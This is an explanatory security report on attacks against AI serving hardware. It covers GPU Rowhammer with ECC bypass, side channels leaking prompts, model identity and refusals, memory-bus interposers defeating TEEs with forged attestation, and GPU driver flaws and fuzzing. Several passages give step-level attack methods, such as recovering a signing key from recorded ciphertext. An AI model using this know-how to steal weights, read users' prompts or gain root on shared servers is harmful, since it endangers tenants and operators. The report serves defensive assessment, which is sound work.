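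GPUBreach works with the IOMMU on because it uses only memory that the IOMMU allows the GPU to access. The driver and the GPU's firmware exchange messages in this memory, and the driver accepts them without checking. A hijacked GPU can replace a message with a false one that gives an excessive length. The driver then copies more data than its buffer can hold and overwrites adjacent data. This eventually lets the attacker change a kernel value of their choice and become root.

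This attack exploits a flaw in NVIDIA's driver, which trusts data from the GPU without checking it. The IOMMU works correctly. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places in the driver where such checks are missing. The attack worked on a range of driver versions and on two other GPU models, where the team simulated the bit flips. NVIDIA could fix these flaws in software, and the team recommends that the driver treat everything from the GPU as untrusted.

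The attacker must also know where certain data is in the kernel's memory, and the operating system randomises these locations. The team assumes that the attacker learns them from a separate side channel, but didn't demonstrate this step.

On the invented law firms' server, this attack would combine three threats that the table lists separately. Birch's scanner would flip a bit in GPU memory, use direct memory access to reach the host, and exploit the driver to take control of it. This would expose both Ash's contracts and the operator's weights. Any program with ordinary access to the GPU could use the attack to become root, even on a server with only one customer.

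### A much stronger attack

Error correction still seemed to stop all these attacks, because bit flips were so rare that two almost never occurred close together. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) tried to produce far more flips.

Earlier attacks activated the important rows no more often than the decoys, or only about twice as often. Repeating reads of the important rows didn't help, because the GPU merges repeated requests for a row. The team distributed the requests in a way that prevents this merging. They also found that the memory's defence acts only about once in every 72 refresh intervals, so they could concentrate on the important row most of the time and add extra decoys at the end. The row received up to 110,000 activations per refresh period, 6.6 times as many as in GPUHammer.

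Both methods were tested on four Ampere cards with error correction off. The table shows the time from the start of the search for weak bits until the attacker controlled the page tables.

| Card | Flips per gigabyte with GPUThor | Time with GPUHammer's method | Time with GPUThor |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 114,000 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| RTX A5000 | 377,000 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
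| RTX A4500 | 75,000 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A4000 | 72,000 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |

The per-gigabyte figures are extrapolated from four banks on each card, which together hold half a gigabyte on the A6000 and a quarter of a gigabyte on the others. The banks on each card gave broadly similar results, so the extrapolation is probably reasonable.

### What error correction repairs, detects and misses

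The usual kind of ECC corrects one wrong bit in a block of data and detects two. A very small code shows how. It has seven bits, numbered 1 to 7, and one extra bit. The memory always stores them so that they pass two checks:

- The position numbers of all the 1s, combined by XOR, give zero. (XOR compares numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever an odd number of them have a 1.)
- The total number of 1s, including the extra bit, is even.

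Suppose there are 1s at positions 1, 2 and 3 and in the extra bit. Both checks pass, because 1 XOR 2 XOR 3 is 0 and there are four 1s. Now some bits flip:

| Flipped positions | XOR result | Number of 1s | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 (odd) | Flips position 5 back, which repairs the data |
| 5 and 6 | 3 | 6 (even) | Reports an error but can't locate it |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 7 | 7 (odd) | Flips position 7, which adds a fourth error |

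Three flips produce the same check results as a single error at position 7, so the error-correcting code flips that bit. All eight bits are then 1, both checks pass, and the memory delivers wrong data as if it were correct.

NVIDIA doesn't publish its error-correcting code, but Lin and colleagues infer from its behaviour that the cards store eight check bits for every 16 bytes of data. A code needs nine check bits to correct every single-bit error and detect every double-bit error in 16 bytes. Either their inference is wrong in some detail or a few double-bit errors could also go unnoticed.

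The number of flips matters so much because double flips, where two flips land in the same block, grow with its square. If *n* flips land at random among *N* blocks, the expected number of pairs sharing a block is about *n*²/2*N*. A bank on the A6000 has about 8.4 million blocks of 16 bytes. GDDRHammer's 129 flips per bank give an expected 0.001 pairs per bank, or about 0.4 on the whole card. GPUThor's 14,311 flips per bank give about 12 pairs per bank.

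This simple estimate comes close to what the team found:

| Card | Double flips expected in four banks | Double flips found |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 49 | 53 |
| RTX A5000 | 266 | 306 |
| RTX A4500 | 10 | 15 |
| RTX A4000 | 10 | 13 |

The real numbers are a little higher, partly because the flips weren't spread evenly across banks. The A5000 also had two triple flips, which ECC would miss.

### Root access with error correction on

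The team could switch on error correction (ECC) only for the A6000, because the cloud provider hosting the other three cards didn't allow it. Hammering four banks of the A6000 caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one triple flip that it missed.

An attacker can use even a detected error to disrupt service, because it stops every program on the card until someone resets the GPU. The attack caused about one such error per hour. If each repair takes 0.3 hours, as one study of cloud GPUs found, the machine would be unavailable about 23 per cent of the time (0.3 ÷ 1.3).

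The team also gained root access in two ways. In one, the triple flip let the attacking program keep running normally. The program could then use GPUBreach's attack on the driver, so this method works with the IOMMU enabled.

The other method uses a double flip. The GPU detects the error, but the driver takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the running programs. In the meantime, the attacker can use the corrupted page table to change the host's memory in less than a millisecond. The 10-millisecond delay is too short for the attack on the driver, so this method needs the IOMMU to be off. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in suitable positions.

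The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gained root access on all four cards with ECC on, but the researchers demonstrated this only on the A6000. They assumed that the attacker was the card's only user, so they didn't show one cloud customer attacking another.

With ECC, preparing the attack took about four days and running it took less than two minutes. Without ECC, the whole attack took about a minute. A patient attacker could accept the delay, but it gives defenders time to notice. The GPU counts the errors it corrects, and a sudden rise could reveal the hammering. However, the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and an attacker can read it too. The team used error corrections to tell when they had found weak bits.

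ECC and the IOMMU work better together, because the IOMMU blocks the double-flip method and forces the attacker to rely on triple flips, which are much rarer. If flips were spread randomly, four banks of the A6000 would contain only about 0.03 triple flips on average, and the whole card about three. The team found one, so either it was lucky or flips tend to cluster. At the team's pace of about a day per bank, searching all 384 banks would take over a year, although an attacker could hammer several banks at once.

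OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research, therefore advises its GPU operators to check that both protections are on. It warns that a driver update alone doesn't fully solve the problem. It prioritizes shared machines, machines with GDDR6 cards, and machines whose users can run any GPU program. A lasting fix would need hardware changes, such as stronger error correction or memory that counts the activations of every row.

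### Combining bit flips with software flaws

All these attacks require the attacker to run code on the GPU. A tenant can do this, but someone who can only send prompts to a chatbot can't. However, a flaw in the serving framework could let an outsider run code inside its container, and the attacker might then use Rowhammer to get from the container to the host.

Cascade, a study from March 2026, combines hardware faults with software flaws to attack a system made up of several AI components. Such a system might use one model to filter requests and another to answer them. A bit flip that damages the filter would do little by itself, and a software flaw that lets someone submit a harmful request might not matter while the filter works, but together they could defeat the system. An assessor who rates each weakness separately could dismiss both, so the attack tree should join them under an AND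 node.

### Data-centre GPUs with HBM

The largest AI models mostly run on data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked chips next to the processor. None of the five attacks from GPUHammer to GPUThor has flipped a bit in HBM. GPUHammer failed on an A100 and GPUThor failed on an A30, both of which have HBM. GPUThor also failed on six other card types or families without HBM, including the L4, the L40 and the RTX 4090. It worked only on Ampere-generation cards with GDDR6, but not every Ampere card is vulnerable.

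These failures are weaker evidence than the successes. Lin and colleagues tested one gigabyte on each of the resistant cards, using patterns developed for the vulnerable ones. The resistant cards may have different defences that need a different pattern. Memory chips also vary, and manufacturers solder them to the card, so researchers have to buy or rent a whole GPU for each test.

HBM isn't physically immune to bit flips. Lin and colleagues note in GPUHammer that other researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 activations, using special test equipment. Newer memory also has error correction inside the chips. On the attack's website, Lin and colleagues say this correction probably hides single flips on the H100, but patterns that flip several bits might get past it.

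From the A100 onwards, data-centre GPUs can also limit many detected errors to the program they affect, which makes it harder to crash other customers' work. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each customer a separate part of the memory, and confidential mode assigns whole GPUs to one customer. Both keep different customers' data out of the same bank, so one customer can't hammer another's data directly. Lin and colleagues say it is unknown whether the GPUBreach attack would work in either mode.

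For now, the demonstrated danger is greatest for operators who rent or share cheaper workstation cards. Two cloud companies offered the A6000 and A4000 with error correction off by default when the GPUBreach team checked. A customer who rents such a card should check the error correction setting on the machine itself and ask the provider about the IOMMU, which the customer may not be able to inspect.

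## Laboratory attacks that read secrets

An attacker can read a user's prompt or a company's weights without changing any bits. Computers sometimes leave data where the next program can read it. They also leak information through side channels, which are unintended signals such as timing, message size or electromagnetic emissions. The access an attacker needs ranges from an account on the victim's server to a few minutes alone with the machine.

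### Data left behind on a shared GPU

Each group of processors in a GPU has a small, fast scratch area called local memory. Sorensen and Khlaaf found that GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm didn't clear this memory when one program finished and another began (*LeftoverLocals*, 2024). They wrote a program that copied whatever it found there, and ran it while a victim chatted with a seven-billion-parameter language model on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a gaming card.

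Each copy yielded about 5.5 megabytes, and the copies made during one query totaled 181 megabytes. Most of this was intermediate arithmetic. To turn it into text, the attacker worked out which openly available model the victim was using, then looked for the inputs to the model's last layer. These fit in local memory, so the attacker could repeat the final calculation with the public weights and read the answer. The attack worked across processes and containers, but only against a model whose weights the attacker could download.

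By February 2024, Qualcomm had patched some devices, and Imagination, another GPU designer, had released a fix. Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 chips, but a MacBook Air with an M2 was still vulnerable. AMD was still considering what to do. NVIDIA said its cards weren't affected, possibly because earlier researchers had already found similar leaks in them.

The flaw is now mainly of historical interest, but the test for it is still useful. One program fills local memory with a known value, and a second program belonging to another user looks for it. On the law firms' server, the operator could run this test between the two scanners in an afternoon.

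### Timing a neighbour

Clearing memory doesn't stop an attacker from measuring how busy another tenant is. Two tenants that use the same component slow each other slightly, so an attacker can tell when the victim is active by repeatedly timing its own work.

The easiest version requires only an account on a model service that shares its key-value cache between users, as the law firms' server does. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) explains that a prompt that begins with cached text gets a faster answer. An attacker can guess how another user's prompt begins, check the response time, and extend the guess piece by piece. Giving each tenant a separate cache prevents this, but the server then repeats some work.

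In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found that NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU partitions still share two things on the GH200, a module that combines a processor and a GPU. One is a set of 256 counters that track how often the GPU reads each region of main memory. The other is the driver, which moves a page into the faster GPU memory after 256 reads. An attacker can trigger and time these moves, which take longer when the driver is busy with the victim's work.

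The team recorded these delays 100 times for each of 20 language models and trained a classifier on them. The classifier identified the victim's model about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a random guess. A classifier trained on one cloud's machine and tested on another's was right 72 per cent of the time. The attacker could also estimate how many tokens the victim had processed, with an average error of 4.6.

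The test conditions favoured the attacker. The victim always ran one of the 20 known models, and the token estimate assumed one prompt at a time. The test across two clouds relied on the burst of activity when a model loads. A production server may load its model once and then answer overlapping requests for days.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues also built a covert channel, in which a program hidden in one partition deliberately sends data to a cooperating program in another. It carried about 8,500 bits per second with an error rate of 1.5 per cent. At that rate, a 256-bit key would take 0.03 seconds to send, while the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, would take about five months.

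NVIDIA told the researchers that it didn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and tenants who don't trust each other don't share NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply, correctly, that their attack doesn't require a shared NVLink, since the contention is in the counters and the driver. NVIDIA's description of the leak as coarse is fair for model names and token counts, but not for a channel that can transmit a key in a fraction of a second.

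### Separate GPUs in the same server

Tenants who each have a whole GPU can still share the server's main memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) timed an attacker's reads from main memory while a victim's GPU wrote to it. The IOMMU looks up each new page that the victim's GPU accesses, using tables that are also in main memory. A victim that writes to many pages causes many lookups, which appear to delay the attacker's reads.

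In a controlled test, the delay was about 80 nanoseconds. Switching off the IOMMU removed it, but that would be a poor defence because the IOMMU also blocks some of the Rowhammer attacks on the host. Placing the two tenants on different memory controllers works better. On a two-processor server, this cut the delay from 336 to 0.3 nanoseconds.

The team then attacked language models that kept some of their data in main memory. The length of the slowdown showed how long the model took to answer, and so roughly how many tokens it produced. When the recording divided cleanly into separate requests, the estimated and true lengths had a rank correlation of up to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. On the three larger models in the main test, the recording divided cleanly in only six of nine runs. The researchers had set the answer lengths in advance. In a test where answers could end without a preset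 length, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.80.

The attacker could also tell whether some models had refused a request, because their refusals were short. On a small Qwen model, the attacker distinguished refusals from answers with 95.5 per cent balanced accuracy, where chance is 50 per cent. On a larger Qwen model, accuracy was 65 per cent in one run and 82 per cent in another, and a third run failed. Mistral-7B gave no signal, because it answered most of the forbidden questions at full length.

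The most useful result for operators is that the attack did no better than chance against vLLM with a cache in main memory, a combination used in production, because the server wrote to memory in short bursts. Requests less than about a second apart also appeared as one. When the victim generated two answers at a time, the attacker's software detected only two separate events in 60 requests. Requests would normally overlap on a busy cluster, so the 0.99 figure doesn't apply there. The attack also needs heavy memory traffic, and an attacker who has to generate it may attract attention.

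Direct links between GPUs also leak information. *NVBleed* (2025) used timing and hardware performance counters on NVLink to identify applications on another GPU in the same virtual machine. Between two virtual machines, the researchers could tell which 3D character the victim was rendering, but this is still far from recovering a prompt.

There is less evidence about models inside TEEs. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes that nobody had systematically studied whether a language model's memory accesses reveal its data there. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that NVIDIA restricts some precise timers in confidential mode to hinder timing attacks. But Asad and Grunseid could still use the GPU's global timer for their measurements, and Song and colleagues' attacker used the same kind of clock, so the restriction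 alone would probably not stop that attack.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Chatbots usually send an answer in many small pieces as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text of each piece but not its length, because the encrypted version is longer by a constant amount. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi can therefore see the size of each piece and the time between pieces without access to the server. A TEE on the server doesn't prevent this, because the messages have to leave it.

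In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether such sequences reveal the topic of a prompt. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each version 100 times to 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognize the money laundering question and tested them on versions that hadn't appeared in training. The score combined precision and recall, with 100 for a perfect classifier and about 50 for guessing. The classifiers scored above 97 for 17 of the models. The lowest score was 71, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

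A spy looking for one conversation in 10,000 can tolerate very few false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or projected that, for those 17 models, a spy could catch 5 to 20 per cent of the money-laundering conversations with no false alarms.

This projection is fragile. The published percentages imply that each test had about 2,300 unrelated questions, so 100 per cent precision means none of them caused a false alarm. A single false alarm would correspond to about 4.3 in 10,000. With one target conversation per 10,000 unrelated ones, a spy who caught 10 per cent of the targets would then have a precision of 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 4.3), or 2.3 per cent. A test of this size is too small to reliably distinguish a nearly perfect surveillance tool from one that is usually wrong. McDonald and Bar Or advise caution about their projection. However, a spy who watched the same person for weeks could combine many weak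 signals.

They also tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect:

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Add text of random length to each message | 97.5 | 92.9 |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2 | 94.8 |
| Insert fake messages | 98.1 | 93.3 |

Sending tokens in batches worked much better for most other models. Fake messages doubled or tripled the traffic.

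The drop of about five points matters more than its size suggests, because the five models that scored between 89 and 94 in the original tests had a precision of at most 2.3 per cent when the spy caught 10 per cent of the target conversations. McDonald and Bar Or think random padding is probably enough against current techniques, though not against better ones.

OpenAI and Microsoft added random padding in 2025, and xAI and Mistral also deployed fixes. Some other providers declined to act, and others didn't reply. Cloudflare had added similar padding in 2024 after an earlier attack used token lengths to reconstruct answers.

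Batching also leaves some information exposed. An observer can group packets that arrive at steady intervals and estimate how many tokens each contains, according to *NetEcho* (2025), which compares six kinds of traffic leak across seven deployments and defences. McDonald and Bar Or collected their data before the fixes, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. An assessor should therefore record traffic from the current service instead of relying on the old scores.

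### Recovering weights from electromagnetic emissions

A company that sells a camera or robot with a model inside gives every buyer physical access to the weights. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on this kind of device. The target was NVIDIA's Jetson, a small computer with a built-in GPU.

A chip's electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it processes. To recover a model's weights, an attacker gives the model known inputs and records the emissions with a probe near the chip. For each possible value of a weight, the attacker predicts how the emissions should vary across the inputs. The value whose predicted emissions best match the recordings is probably correct. The attacker then repeats the process for the next weight.

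The researchers recovered weights from image-recognition networks this way. A large language model has billions of weights and usually runs on a much bigger chip that does far more calculations at once, so the result doesn't show that the method would work in a data centre. An attacker with that much access to a server would probably look for an easier route anyway.

### Devices on the memory bus

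One way to read secrets is to tap the connection between the processor and main memory. A TEE encrypts the data on this connection, so an attacker should see only ciphertext. In 2025, two groups of researchers defeated this protection with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket.

| Attack | Memory type | What the interposer does | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
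| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects memory addresses | Under €50 |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records traffic | Up to about $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records traffic | Under $1,000 |

The cost figures come from KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM; Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025); and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026).

The two recording attacks work because the encryption is deterministic: the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a program processes a secret number two bits at a time. For each pair of bits, it copies one of four table entries to a fixed place in memory. The attacker first learns what each entry looks like when encrypted there:

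```
Secret bits    Ciphertext at the fixed address
    00                     7F
    01                     3A
    10                     C4
    11                     19
```

If the interposer later records 3A, 19 and 7F, the attacker can tell that the secret is 01 11 00 without knowing the encryption key.

Chuang and colleagues used this idea against the program that signs Intel's attestation keys. Each signature requires a new secret number *k*, which the program processes in small groups of bits with the help of a table. The signature itself consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. Anyone who knows *k* and the hash *h* of the signed message can calculate the private key *d*:

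*d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) ÷ *r*

(The arithmetic is modulo a publicly known number.) Recording one signature was enough.

The attacker also needs control of the server's software. The interposer could monitor only one of at least 16 memory channels, so the researchers changed the operating system to put the important data on that channel. They also forced the processor to fetch data from memory instead of its cache, and paused the protected program at chosen moments. A cloud operator can do all of this, but a visitor who can only install the interposer can't.

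The attacks targeted Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 server processors. AMD's chips have a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor but not from a device on the memory bus.

Battering RAM is an active attack that makes two addresses lead to the same memory cells, so the attacker can reach protected data through the unprotected address. According to Intel (2025), this gives the attacker arbitrary read and write access to memory protected by SGX, Intel's older kind of TEE. Some systems check for duplicate addresses at start-up, but the interposer can create them after the check.

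Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers had stronger memory encryption, which also detected tampering and replayed data. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave this up to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Language models need that much memory, so the old design isn't realistic for AI servers.

### How a stolen processor key undermines trust in the GPU

The processor and the GPU produce separate attestation reports, and the customer relies on the software in the confidential VM to make sure that the two belong together. A stolen processor key breaks this connection:

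1. The attacker extracts a signing key from one Intel server that has all its security updates.
2. The attacker uses the key to sign a false report, which states that an ordinary VM is a confidential VM running approved software.
3. The ordinary VM presents a genuine GPU report from another computer as its own.
4. The customer finds both reports valid and sends prompts or weights to a machine where the attacker can read them.

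Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on applications built with dstack, a tool from Phala Network. They passed NVIDIA's attestation while running the web interface of a language model with no TEE protection. They didn't extract a key from the GPU or break its encryption. The false reports work on any processor, not only the one the key came from.

Attackers don't always need physical access to steal such a key. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor and extracted the secret seed behind its attestation keys. A firmware update can't replace a seed built into the chip, so a service may have to reject some genuine processors to be safe from this attack.

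### Should physical attacks count?

Intel and AMD say these interposer attacks are outside their threat models. NVIDIA also excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its threat model for confidential GPUs. Intel points out that it documented the limits of its memory encryption in 2021, and it didn't plan to issue a CVE (a public identifier for a known vulnerability) for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the later TEE.fail attack doesn't change this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations.

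This position is reasonable because no memory encryption can protect against every change to the hardware, and large cloud companies guard their buildings. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that a random attacker can't walk into a Google data centre and start attaching devices to memory modules. The researchers controlled their test machines, so their results don't show that someone could fit an interposer in a working data centre unnoticed.

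Critics reply that customers buy TEEs because they don't want to trust the operator, who has physical access to the hardware. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the purpose of a TEE as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. Some sellers explicitly promise protection against physical access. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, list "someone with physical access" among the parties who could read an unprotected model's data, and write that confidential computing "closes this gap". Their study measured speed and didn't test this claim.

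Chuang and colleagues found the widest gap in blockchain networks, where anyone can add a server if its attestation is valid. The operator may be anonymous and have the machine on a desk, so nobody guards the hardware against its owner. A threat model that excludes physical attacks therefore leaves out the most obvious attacker on these networks, the operator.

Excluding physical attacks is much more reasonable for a customer who trusts a large cloud company's physical security but worries about its remote administrators or a compromised hypervisor than for one who wants protection from the company itself. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* estimates that the TEE.fail attack takes 15 minutes. A bribed technician might well have that long. WhatsApp's auditors excluded physical attacks on the chips in Meta's data centres, but Trail of Bits reports that Meta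 had to restrict which processors the service trusts.

Similar restrictions are now the main defence. Intel suggests that platform owners use certificates to identify the machines they control, and some blockchain projects are adding server location checks or lists of approved processors. These measures make it harder to use a key stolen elsewhere, but they don't stop an insider at an approved site. Intel also recommends an integrity mode on newer Xeons against attacks like Battering RAM. Chuang and colleagues expect memory-bus attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future because, according to Intel, a microcode update can't change the encryption engine in current processors.

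## Taking apart firmware, drivers and closed components

The TEE.fail attack got past a GPU's attestation with a genuine report from another machine, so it didn't test the GPU's own protections. Those protections are hard to test because NVIDIA publishes only an outline of how they work. Assessors examine such closed parts by reverse engineering, working out a product's design from its behaviour and its files. The source code of GPU drivers may be public, but it is too long for anyone to read closely, so assessors read the most exposed parts and use fuzzing to look for flaws in the rest.

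### Mapping NVIDIA's confidential mode

NVIDIA's kernel driver is open source, so Gu and colleagues added logging to record which part of the H100 each message went to. CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, is closed source. But it uses the OpenSSL library for encryption, so the team loaded a modified copy that recorded which keys CUDA used.

They then compared the logs with NVIDIA's patents. The patents describe many possible designs and don't show which one NVIDIA built. The logs show what the driver sends but not what happens inside the GPU. Together they pointed to four main components:

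| Component | Role in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Checks and starts the firmware of the GPU System Processor |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and agrees encryption keys with the driver |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Decrypts data, checks signed commands, clears memory and probably produces attestation reports |
| Copy engines | Encrypt and decrypt large amounts of data entering or leaving protected memory |

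The FSP handles attestation according to a 2023 NVIDIA talk, but SEC2 does according to the patents. Gu and colleagues couldn't determine which processor does it, but both are inside the trusted part of the GPU, so it makes little difference to an attacker on the host.

The GPU starts up by secure boot, in which each stage checks the next stage's signature before running it:

1. Permanent code in the FSP checks the FSP's own firmware. On some boards, a separate security chip checks it as well.
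2. The driver puts two pieces of GSP firmware in ordinary main memory and tells the FSP where to find the smaller one.
3. The FSP copies this piece, checks NVIDIA's signature and starts it.
4. The small piece copies the main GSP firmware into the GPU, checks it and starts the GSP.

A hostile host could alter the firmware while it is in main memory, but the signature check would then fail. According to an NVIDIA engineer's forum post, the GSP starts SEC2 next. The team couldn't observe this step, because it happens entirely inside the GPU.

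### The protected link

During start-up, the driver and the GSP agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it: six for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the eight copy engines. Each copy engine has two keys for ordinary programs and two for the kernel, one for each direction.

The GPU can't read the confidential VM's private memory, so the two exchange data through a staging buffer, an area of main memory that the host can also read and change. To send model weights, for example, software in the VM should encrypt them and put the ciphertext in the buffer. A copy engine then fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into protected GPU memory. Each channel also keeps a counter that affects the encryption and increases with every message. If the host resends an old message, the counter no longer matches and the check fails.

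Confidential mode also blocks most of the host's direct access to the GPU's registers, the small storage locations that control the chip. Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million positions in the H100's register space. With confidential mode off, 7.94 per cent returned a nonzero value, compared with 0.02 per cent (1,042 positions) with it on. NVIDIA doesn't document what most registers do, so the team couldn't tell whether any of the 1,042 were dangerous. The scan also didn't test whether the host could write to them.

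### What the host could still see

The team found six routes by which data travels between the VM and the GPU:

| Route | Protected | Exposed to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Commands from the driver to the GSP | Contents of commands and replies | Headers and queue positions, which the host can also change |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Contents | Timing that depends on the size of the transfer |
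| Reports of memory errors | Contents | A pointer that moves when an error occurs |
| Unified memory, which moves data between main and GPU memory | Contents of most commands, and signatures on the set-up commands | The set-up queue and its progress signals |
| Clearing of freed GPU memory | Signatures on the commands | The commands themselves and the signal that they have finished |
| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown | Unknown |

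The GSP commands were the most exposed. An attacker can't read or forge a command, but can read its header, which sometimes reveals the type of command. The driver and the GSP use the queue positions to find the next message to read. An attacker who changes these positions might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting this information too.

The timing leak is less serious. The team recorded 4,394 transfers during the life of one VM. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, but sizes within that lower range were hard to tell apart by timing.

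SEC2 sends the memory-clearing signal unprotected because it can decrypt but not encrypt. A host that faked the signal could presumably make the driver treat memory as clean before it is, although Gu and colleagues don't report trying this.

The CUDA route matters most to customers because it carries prompts and weights, but the team understood it least. They saw CUDA request the right kinds of keys but could only infer how it used them. Asad and Grunseid later added some evidence from the newer B200. While copying 8.25 gibibytes from the GPU, they recorded 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 gibibytes, which suggests that large transfers are encrypted. But they were measuring speed, and their count doesn't show whether smaller items, such as the settings for each GPU program, have the same protection.

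These leaks exposed no prompts or model weights, but they show an assessor which parts of NVIDIA's older software still need changes to protect against a hostile host.

The map also goes out of date quickly. Gu and colleagues used driver versions 550 and 570, while Asad and Grunseid used 595. Earlier drivers signed memory-clearing commands with a key they also used for other work, and newer ones have a separate key. From the Blackwell generation onwards, SEC2 can start the GSP in the FSP's place. An assessor who relies on the H100's boot sequence when testing a B200 may therefore test the wrong component.

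In *MOLE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2025) broke the protection of research designs that keep most of the GPU's software outside the trusted part of the system. Their attack used a small processor inside Arm's Mali GPUs that the designers had overlooked.

### Reading a GPU driver's source

A GPU driver runs in the kernel, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in it may take over the whole machine. Every program that uses the GPU, including a tenant's program in a container, has to reach the driver. The driver must also handle complicated input. *Moneta* (Jung, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes one NVIDIA command that contains objects nested three levels deep. It also reports about 925,000 lines of code in NVIDIA's open kernel driver, 225,000 in AMD's and 83,000 in Arm's Mali driver.

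A reviewer usually starts with the commands that an ordinary user can send, because 925,000 lines are too many to read with equal care. The security company Quarkslab took this approach to the memory functions in NVIDIA's driver and published two flaws in October 2025.

One function treated every block of memory as belonging to a particular GPU, but the driver also lets programs create blocks that belong to none. Using one of these crashed the operation. The other flaw was that the driver keeps a shared list of operations in progress and stores each entry in temporary memory, which the kernel releases if the operation crashes. The list then still points to the released memory, which an attacker may be able to fill with other data. Quarkslab used this error, called a use-after-free, to gain root access from an ordinary account.

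An automated test would probably have recorded a crash caused by a missing GPU as a minor bug. Seeing what the crash left behind required someone who understood the surrounding code. NVIDIA fixed the first flaw and introduced a safer way to store the list entries, but apparently used it in only one function. Quarkslab warns that other functions may still be vulnerable, although it didn't test them.

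The demonstration ran on a laptop and depended partly on its webcam driver. The exploit would probably not work on an AI server, which has no webcam and is normally busy, because it usually fails under constant heavy load. However, the flaws were in driver code that servers also use, and a different exploit might have worked.

Once researchers know what kind of mistake to look for, they can automate some of the code reading. *PhantomMap* used static analysis, which examines code without running it, to find every place where Arm's Mali drivers made two particular mistakes in mapping memory. It found 15 chains of operations that an attacker could exploit.

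New flaws keep appearing, such as a use-after-free in NVIDIA's May 2026 bulletin that scored 8.8 on CVSS, a standard severity scale from 0 to 10. In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a customer with an isolated network asked whether patching was mandatory, since an attacker would need local access. Every tenant on a server like the law firms' already has that access.

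### Fuzzing a driver

Syzkaller, Google's open-source fuzzer for operating system kernels, sends them huge numbers of unusual inputs and has found thousands of Linux bugs, according to *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025). Its inputs are sequences of system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. *SyzParam* (2025) describes how it uses coverage, a record of which code has run, to choose what to try next:

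1. Syzkaller generates a sequence of calls from descriptions of their formats.
2. It runs the sequence on a kernel that records coverage.
3. If the sequence reaches new code, syzkaller removes the unnecessary calls and keeps the rest.
4. It makes small changes to the sequences it has kept and tries again.

GPU drivers are difficult to test. Many commands work only if they contain identifiers that the driver issued earlier, and a random guess will almost never be right. The driver also needs a GPU to respond to it, so a team can normally run only one test per GPU at a time.

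Jung and colleagues got around both problems by running real graphics and computing programs in a virtual machine with a GPU and saving snapshots of the whole machine. They then restored the snapshots on a server with no GPU, where software imitated the GPU's responses. Each restored driver already had valid identifiers and work in progress. The team tested each driver for 24 hours with 128 copies running at once, which came to about 51 million inputs for NVIDIA's driver.

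They measured coverage in basic blocks, short stretches of code that the processor runs from beginning to end without branching:

| Starting point | NVIDIA | AMD | Arm Mali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither recorded calls nor snapshots of real work | 7,198 | 3,259 | 1,363 |
| Recorded calls only | 7,591 | 3,613 | 1,518 |
| Recorded calls and snapshots | 17,115 | 3,879 | 1,748 |

The full method found ten previously unknown bugs: five in NVIDIA's driver, three in AMD's and two in Arm's. The team confirmed each on a real GPU. Four of the NVIDIA bugs appeared only with snapshots. NVIDIA rated two of these as high severity because they let a program write outside the memory set aside for it. One needed a driver that had already handled 9,441 system calls, a state that a fuzzer starting from nothing would be very unlikely to reproduce.

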